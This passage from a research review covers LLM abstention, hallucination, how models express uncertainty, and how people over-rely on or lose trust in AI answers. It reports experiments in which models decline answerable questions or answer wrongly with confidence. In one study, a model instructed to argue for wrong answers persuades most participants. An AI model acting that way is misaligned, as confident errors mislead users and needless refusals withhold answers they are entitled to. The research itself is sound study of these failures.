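An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained models to label each answer "sure" or "unsure", and counted "unsure" as an abstention. The model gave ten answers to each question. Training rewarded it for labeling an answer "sure" if at least half of the ten shared it, for labeling it "unsure" if fewer did, and separately for being correct. On the kind of question used in training, the share that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, not counting "unsure" answers, rose from 49% to 59%. On unfamiliar question sets, the share fell from 68% to 62% for trivia, from 65% to 52% for science exams, and from 37% to 22% for questions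 from Google searches. An older method, which trains a model to decline the questions it previously got wrong, lowered the trivia share from 68% to 26%.

### Stating the cost of an error

If accuracy scores encourage guessing, stating a penalty for errors in the prompt should make a model guess less. Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models, and measured how the choice of score affects a simple check against hallucination. In the check, each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, the system replaced the answer with "I don't know". The table gives the results per 100 questions when the prompt stated no penalty. The numbers of wrong answers are approximations calculated from the published scores.

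| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71, 61 | 28, 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49, 42 | 44, 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49, 36 | 47, 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37, 34 | 30, 20 |

The check prevented many more errors than right answers, but a ranking by accuracy would have reflected only the lost right answers. With one point deducted for each error, all four models scored higher with the check. Stating that penalty in the prompt also helped without any check, raising GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 per hundred questions and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, the excessive guessing described earlier remained.

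The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting such a check. It does not test whether training for accuracy made models prone to guessing. Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped even when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, but they used a different procedure there, in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

Another of their results shows that a model can decline many questions and lose few correct answers by doing so. When told that errors carried no penalty and that it should always guess, GPT-5-mini, which had declined most of the questions, gave roughly 62 more answers per 100 questions but only about 6 more correct ones.

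### Abstaining more without following the threshold

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried in *I-CALM* to improve abstention through instructions alone. They told models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. They also asked models to state their confidence and gave them five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model declined to answer, they made it guess in a second request so they could count the right answers it had withheld.

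On PopQA, a set of factual questions about famous and obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini gave about 45 right and 52 wrong answers per 100 questions without these instructions, and 36 right and 20 wrong with them. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. When simply told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its right answers, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions.

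Under the announced scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and not answering earns 0.4, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%. Only about 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right, so it must have answered many questions below that threshold. Its responses would have earned about 34 points per 100 questions, while never answering would have earned 40.

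More extreme payoffs make the mismatch clearer. In a version without the five principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, so that answering was worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from 0.4 to 40 points reduced that share to 28.5%. However, the model still gave 68% of its right answers, even though "I don't know" would now have scored more than any right answer.

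Moon studied this problem directly with twelve versions of the four open models, taken from different stages of post-training. Moon included the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose in the prompt, with t as the threshold for answering. In some runs, Moon also added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

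| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line greatly changed the models' behavior, but the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the models even declined to answer less often as the threshold rose. They were also inconsistent, declining a question at one threshold but answering it at a stricter one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one version. In a further test, Moon told the models how likely their own answer was to be right, such as 80%, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold perfectly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. So the problem can't only be that models fail to estimate their chances of being right.

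When the models abstain this often, they withhold many right answers. They were right on about 47 of 100 questions when they had to answer everything. With the added line and a threshold of 50%, they gave only about 6 right answers and 1 wrong one.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. In a fresh chat, the model judged whether its answer was correct. Moon used questions with known answers to convert the model's probability of "correct" into a realistic chance, then compared that chance with the threshold. At the 50% threshold, this gave about 32 right and 14 wrong answers per 100 questions, a better result when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. However, the method depends on calibrating with suitable questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia and used it on another, it did worse at the 75% threshold than never answering.

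Training on the rule helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. The model answered 17% of questions at the 30% threshold but 31% at the stricter 50% threshold. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But at the 75% threshold, both versions went from answering very few questions to answering over 90% when asked to reply in only a few words.

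The flat response to stricter thresholds may be partly a weakness of smaller models. In the SimpleQA experiment, the leading models abstained more at stricter thresholds in all but one case. But among eight other open models of up to 32 billion parameters, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by at most 4.8 points when the prompt included the added line.

### Evidence from inside models

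Changing a prompt shows how a model responds but not what produces the response, so researchers have also altered models' internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts.

This model declines to answer by default. When a question mentions a familiar name, features that signal familiarity suppress the default and the model answers. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, hallucinations can occur when this mechanism misfires because the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact requested. As a result, the model may invent something about a well-known person but decline to answer about an obscure one.

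IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test in which researchers asked a model about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. It normally declined to answer, but when the researchers added signals of familiarity, it invented an answer. Since the question stayed the same, the familiarity signals evidently can cause a hallucination. The test involved one model and an artificial change, so it does not show how many ordinary hallucinations arise this way.

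Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a similar mechanism in ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions were unanswerable from the information given, for example because a passage did not contain the answer. Just before each reply, they compared the model's raw scores for the likeliest first word of an answer and the likeliest first word of an abstention. The higher score matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

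Typically, about 5% of the internal components had the most influence on this comparison. Components that promoted answering were generally in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. The researchers then amplified the output of each kind up to threefold.

| Change to the model | Answered an unanswerable question | Declined an answerable question |
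|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Amplified components that favor abstaining | 20% | 42% |
| Amplified components that favor answering | 42% | 21% |

Amplification shifted the balance between two kinds of mistake by about ten points but did not reduce their total. Removing the components that favored answering unexpectedly made models switch from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse. It also made them worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so these components evidently do more than push models towards answering.

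The models' internal activity can be used to decide whether to answer a question more accurately than the models do themselves. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of the components they had identified. It decided correctly 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models, and declined only 13% of answerable questions. A similar classifier trained on other, randomly chosen components did no better than the models. On two new sets of questions, the first classifier still outperformed the models, but by about half as much.

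In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a signal of familiarity overrides the model's default of declining to answer. In the ten open models, the push to answer builds up first and the signal to abstain arrives late. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because they cover different models and different questions. Nguyen and colleagues restrict their account to unanswerable questions, which excludes questions that have a right answer the model doesn't know, such as a person's birthday.

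## What a confident wrong answer does to people's judgement

Neither training nor instructions remove every confident error, so the harm depends on how people respond to the ones that reach them. Experiments have found that people often adopt a wrong answer from an AI model when they would have done better alone. But they have also found that people who have seen a few confident errors become wary of a system that is working well.

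### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The five experiments had 3,132 participants, all of whom could decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that this model got wrong almost every time.

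In the first experiment, participants queried the model live, and in the others they saw one of three prerecorded responses. The advice appeared only on request, except in the last experiment, where it appeared automatically. In the "paid" rows of the table, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without and with AI | Right answers, without and with AI |
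|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | 36%, 6% | – |
| 1b: recorded responses | 44%, 3% | – |
| 2: confidence ratings, unpaid | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2: confidence ratings, paid | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3: no confidence ratings, unpaid | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3: reminders of the payment, paid | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4: automatic advice, unpaid | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| 4: automatic advice, paid | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

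The paper's best-known figures come from different experiments. "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% in Experiment 1b. Accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% in the unpaid groups of Experiments 2 to 4 combined. Only Experiment 2 measured confidence. When no money was at stake, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. "I don't know" answers were rarer in that experiment even without AI, possibly because asking for a confidence rating encouraged people to guess.

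If we read those ratings as percentages, people without AI were well calibrated on average: their confidence was 30% and their accuracy was 28%. With AI, their confidence was 76% and their accuracy was 10%, so they were overconfident by 66 percentage points.

Most participants seem to have copied the advice. In the unpaid group of Experiment 2, they asked for it on an average of 5.4 of the six questions. One of the 18 recorded responses (a green turtle) contained an answer that the marking scheme accepted, and a second (a white football uniform, but with blue trim) arguably did too. Someone who copied every response would therefore have scored about 6% to 11%, and the group averaged 9.2%. People without AI got three times as many right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions of ignorance.

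Payment made people ask for advice less often and get more answers right when they had it, but they still answered far too often. Under the payment rule, participants with AI in Experiment 3 would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it and nothing for anyone who said "I don't know" every time.

### What the choice of questions leaves open

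These figures do not estimate how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. In July 2026 they asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same questions. All three failed to identify one character's car but were often right about the other details. With a more accurate model, fewer "I don't know" answers could mean more correct ones. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

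The researchers argue that the advice was too poor for the result to be explained as sensible reliance on a good tool. But participants had no way of knowing how poor it was. If chatbots had usually given them right answers before, trusting this one may have been reasonable. The experiments do show that people failed to notice when that trust was misplaced, even with their own money at stake.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and secretly controlled whether a chatbot's answers were correct. Their three experiments had more than 1,300 participants in total (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, people were right about 46% of the time on their own, 71% with correct advice and 31% with faulty advice. Time pressure and incentives changed overall performance,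 but faulty advice lowered accuracy under all conditions.

With those figures, the advice leaves average accuracy unchanged when it is right about 38% of the time, since 0.38 × 71 + 0.62 × 31 is about 46. This assumes that people's reactions don't depend on how often the advice is right. Most current models are well above that rate on most questions, so access to one can raise a person's average accuracy while still causing errors the person would not have made alone. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted 93% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. They evidently had only a limited ability to tell the two apart.

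### What readers infer from an explanation

One reason people accept wrong answers is that the text gives them little evidence of whether the answer is right, even when the model's computed score would have indicated doubt. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of the information in that score fails to reach readers. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o mini on short trivia questions. Newer models have since replaced all three. Participants read a question and the model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right, without seeing the computed score.

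In each cell of the table, the first number is the ECE (lower is better) and the second is the AUROC (higher is better).

| Model | Computed score | Readers, normal explanation | Readers, wording matched to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

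With normal explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted a roughly even spread of high and low computed scores, so they included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the questions in the experiment but on 85% of the larger set they came from, so readers who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. This can't explain the low AUROCs, though, because overestimating every answer equally doesn't change how readers rank them.

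In a second set of experiments, the models wrote explanations of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers gave lower estimates when the wording was less certain and higher estimates when the explanation was longer. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had nine words and gave no reasons. The extra text made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors, with an average AUROC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word statements.

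The last column of the table shows what could happen if the wording followed the model's score, but no participant used such a system. Each question came with one of the three levels of certainty regardless of the score, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match it. They also chose the cut-offs between the levels to get the best results on the same data, which makes the figures look better than they should. But averaging over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 gives an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.65, both still better than with normal explanations. A further experiment, in which the models rewrote their normal explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results.

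Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the score didn't improve their choices. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful, but most did not know enough about the subject to find a better one.

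### Wrong advice to doctors

Medical experiments suggest that experts' own knowledge only partly protects them from wrong AI answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual reference materials. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

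Doctors given unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop on those three was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that made this comparison. Incorrect AI advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

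The effect can be very large when a system has been reliable at first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
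|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists overcame wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and 12 errors in 40 may not be a realistic rate, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in clinics.

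### Lost trust after a few errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) uses a betting game to show a different kind of harm. In each of 60 rounds, players saw a question, an AI system's answer and the system's confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, then learned whether they had won. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers. The researchers generated the system's answers and confidence themselves.

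In ordinary rounds the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. The confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones very well. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these rounds calibrated, but answers at 60% confidence were always right, whereas calibrated ones would be right 60% of the time. A player who trusted every answer above 45% would have judged about 91% of rounds correctly. Players who saw only ordinary rounds did almost as well, judging 89% correctly.

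Another group saw ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers given with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary rounds. Their average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for the first group, and they judged only 78% of rounds correctly. After the errors they earned about 4.0 cents per round instead of 5.2. A third group instead saw five right answers given with very low confidence. Their bets also fell, but by less, and they earned 4.2 cents per round.

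The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Correct judgements after round 40 | Earned from round 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

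The drop in bets was not statistically significant after one error, but it was after three or more. After round 40, players who had seen five errors could again tell when the system was right almost as well as players who had seen none, but their bets had not recovered at all.

Distrust also spread from one topic to the other. In a version that mixed trivia and mathematics questions, the system made confident errors in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions of that type and by 0.53 cents on questions of the other type.

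Whether this caution counts as harm depends on what the system does next. In the game, the confident errors stopped, so smaller bets only cost the players money. If the errors had continued, betting less would have been sensible, and players couldn't know which would happen. A low bet also mainly shows doubt about how to read the confidence figure rather than distrust of the system's answers, because a player who thought an answer was wrong could bet the full 10 cents that it was.

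### Why feedback changes the result

Players in the betting game learned after every round whether the system had been right. Marcoccia and colleagues describe no such feedback in their procedure, so their participants could have received six wrong answers in a row without finding out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether this difference matters.

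Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two options, and then discussed five of the questions with an AI model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular option. Depending on the group, it argued for the right option in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

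In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 95% of the participants it had always advised correctly, 80% of those it had advised correctly half the time, and 61% of those it had always advised wrongly. In the second experiment, participants weren't told the right answers, and the model persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of the corresponding groups. Four wrong answers in a row had no effect on trust when participants weren't told the answers were wrong.

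People were very unsure about these fifth questions. The third experiment, with 420 students, used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. Students were also randomly assigned to receive the right answers or not. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer after a conversation.

| Model's advice in the first four conversations | Students who learned the right answers | Students who did not |
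|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback made people less likely to follow a bad adviser but more likely to accept a single error from a good one. The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so without feedback the model's record again made no detectable difference. After a conversation with the model, 42% of students adopted its wrong answer, compared with 17% when it gave only a one-line hint. As in the experiments on explanations, more text made a wrong answer more convincing.

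A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first conversation, before either had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than building gradually. The betting game results fit that conclusion. Their third experiment suggests that confirmed successes can also add trust, since the model that was always right persuaded far more students when they received the answers.

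So the same person can rely too much on an AI model and later trust it too little. Someone who starts out trusting a chatbot and never checks its answers about history has no reason to trust it less, however many are wrong. If they then happen to catch several errors, they may trust it less on every subject, including those on which it is reliable. Their trust may recover even more slowly than in the betting game, because players had to keep watching the system get things right, whereas someone who stops using a chatbot no longer sees its right answers.

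In everyday life, people rarely get the kind of feedback these experiments provided. As Jones and colleagues point out, people mostly ask about things they don't already know, the results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer. Programmers, by contrast, often find out within seconds that their code doesn't run. We therefore expect overreliance to last longest where errors are hard to check, and excessive distrust to be more common where errors show up quickly. Testing this would require studies that last weeks or months and use models that haven't been told to persuade. The betting game lasted about seven minutes on average, and a typical conversation in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues lasted just over one minute.

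## Which ways of showing uncertainty help people

People rarely find out afterwards which of a model's answers were wrong, so any warning has to appear with the answer. A good warning would lead people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting many right ones. Researchers have tried percentages, labels, hedges, lists of possible answers and highlighted words. Most of these change how much people trust an answer, but few have helped people get more answers right.

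### Percentages and labels

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They practiced on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, first alone and then with help from an AI model. They could keep their own prediction or use the model's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of the participants also saw how often the model was right about similar people, as a number out of ten.

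Participants who did not see the model's confidence relied on the model about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it relied on the model significantly more when its confidence was above 80%, so seeing it helped them match their trust to the model's reliability. However, their final answers were no more accurate. Working alone, participants were right 65% of the time and the model was right 75% of the time.

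Zhang and colleagues suggest that cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. On a yes-or-no question, a calibrated model's least confident answers are still right at least half the time. If the model is 55% confident, rejecting its answer helps only if the person would be right more than 55% of the time on such cases. Participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. When the model was very confident, people had usually reached the same answer already, so trusting it more changed little. Steyvers and colleagues found the same problem when uncertainty was expressed in words, since their readers could recognize a doubtful answer but seldom knew a better one.

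People can know how accurate a system is overall and still use it poorly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose when they saw its predictions, but only to 49.8%. When a prediction contradicted their own answer, the odds that they adopted it fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence in that answer. Explanations of the predictions did not help, and accuracy with them was 48.8%.

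*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which tested several displays. In June 2025, 5,151 US adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer to a question about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent bubble, icons for sources, or icons together with wording that sounded sure or unsure. High and low confidence appeared with both right and wrong answers, so the experiment also shows how people react to badly miscalibrated scores.

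On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The effect of confidence was small and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 on average. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave five times the correct starting dose of a drug.

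These ratings of a screenshot show that an unjustified high score makes a wrong answer slightly more believable. Because nobody had to act on the answer, the ratings don't measure how many wrong decisions would follow.

The researchers then revealed whether the chatbot had been right. Trust rose by 0.45 points when it had been right and fell by 1.42 when it had been wrong, and the type of display no longer made a significant difference. Across right and wrong answers combined, trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence (by 0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (by 0.41). In the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, confident errors also damaged trust more than right answers given with low confidence.

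People disagree about what a confidence percentage means, which is part of the problem. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users before the experiment. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so the user wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

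Most of the interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed exact. But in the experiment, percentages produced the lowest initial trust, significantly lower than labels such as "high confidence" did. So people's stated preferences are a poor guide to how a display will affect them.

### Hedges in the first person and impersonal hedges

The clearest evidence that showing uncertainty can improve decisions comes from a test of hedges. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Participants could use any source, including the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from replies Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

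The first group saw AI answers without hedges. In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right.

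People who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for those who saw plain answers. Those who saw impersonal hedges answered 67.9% correctly, which was not significantly better than with plain answers. The group without AI did best, at 74.2%. The table gives the detailed results behind these averages.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
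|---|---|---|
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because neither accuracy nor agreement with the AI differed significantly between the two hedged groups. Judging by the table, the two kinds of hedge may work differently. Impersonal hedges mainly affected the answers they came with, since people who saw them handled unhedged wrong answers no better than people who never saw a hedge. First-person hedges seem to have made people more careful with all the system's answers, including unhedged ones. That would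 fit with people being significantly less willing to use the system after first-person hedges (2.91 on a five-point scale) than after impersonal hedges (3.36) or plain answers (3.25). However, the breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory and rests on four questions of each kind.

Hedges also made people more likely to look for other evidence. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged ones. Hedging reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, since people who saw a hedged wrong answer still did worse than people who saw no AI answer.

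### What readers take a probability word to mean

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with a given phrase.

| Opening phrase | Share who would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
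| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Few writers would expect readers' average interpretations of "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" to differ by 16 points, and these averages hide how much individual readers differ. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. A chatbot that always used "possible" to mean exactly 42% would therefore still mislead many users.

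The same person may also react differently in another language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 for each language pair. Participants saw hard geography questions and the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening was strongly confident, they relied on 66% of answers in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English.

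This can be consistent with the finding by Terranova and colleagues that Japanese speakers assign lower probabilities to the most confident phrases, because the two experiments measured different things. Someone who expects polite speakers to hedge may read a phrase as meaning 70% and still think that is high enough to act on.

Rathi and colleagues combined these reliance rates with the errors of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In English, 11.3% of its strongly confident answers to exam questions were wrong. If people rely on 66% of such answers, whether right or wrong, about 7.5% of all its strongly confident answers are errors that people accept. In Japanese, with 14.9% of such answers wrong and a reliance rate of 79%, the figure is 11.7%. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but Japanese users were also more willing to rely on hedged answers, which reduces the protection that hedging gives them.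 A developer who looked only at the model's output might have missed this and concluded that Japanese users were safer.

People tend to rely even more on answers that don't indicate how confident the model is than on strongly confident ones, so they are likely to rely heavily on an answer when a model leaves out its hedges.

### Whether a model should hedge as people do

Ulmer and colleagues argue that models should imitate some of the ways people express doubt. Hedges fit naturally into conversation, and people understand them without training. Vague words also show that an estimate is rough, while a percentage can make it look more precise than it is. Hedging may also protect trust. In studies of conversations between people, confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged was more resilient.

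People hedge for reasons besides doubt, such as politeness, fear of blame, or the rank of the person they are talking to. Models have picked up some of these habits from their training text. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles. In a neutral setting, most models either expressed no uncertainty or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. In the role of a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Calibration also varied drastically from one role to another.

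Giving a model a role also distorts the confidence figures it states. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that three models from 2024 stated higher confidence when they answered as an expert than as a layperson, although their accuracy was similar. Their confidence also followed stereotypes about race, gender and age. Such figures therefore mostly reflect the role rather than how likely the answer is to be correct.

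In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 102 of the 186 people who saw hedges thought the system had trouble answering that particular question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought instead that it was avoiding legal responsibility or trying to appear thoughtful. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as a legal disclaimer has no reason to check the answer.

The case for models imitating people's vocabulary is therefore much stronger than the case for imitating their habits. Ulmer and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They want a model to use similar expressions in every conversation for answers that are similarly likely to be correct, and they don't want it to seem more human than it already does.

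### Lists of possible answers

A low confidence score gives people a reason to doubt an answer but no alternative to it. A list of possible answers gives them alternatives, and a longer list means the model is less certain. The usual way to build such lists is conformal prediction, which ensures that they contain the right answer at a rate chosen in advance.

Suppose the makers of a digit classifier want it to give lists of possible digits that contain the right one 90% of the time. They take 99 images with known answers and note the confidence score the model gives to the right digit in each. They rank these scores from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.15, the list for a new image contains every digit with a score above 0.15.

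| New image | Highest scores | List |
|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 | 0.97 for 7, 0.02 for 1 | 7 |
| A smudged digit | 0.48 for 4, 0.40 for 9, 0.07 for 7 | 4 or 9 |

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, and all 100 are ranked by the score of their right digit, the new image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. In 90 of those places its score is above the cut-off, so the right digit is on the list 90% of the time. This holds even if the scores aren't calibrated. If an overconfident model often gives the right digit a tiny score, the cut-off falls and the lists grow longer, but they contain the right digit just as often.

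This guarantee is also an average. If 80% of the images are clear and their lists contain the right digit 97% of the time, the lists for the smudged ones could contain it only 62% of the time and the overall rate would still be 90%. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs unlike the original 99. A shoe that scores 0.99 as a "2" gets a list containing only 2, which makes the model look certain.

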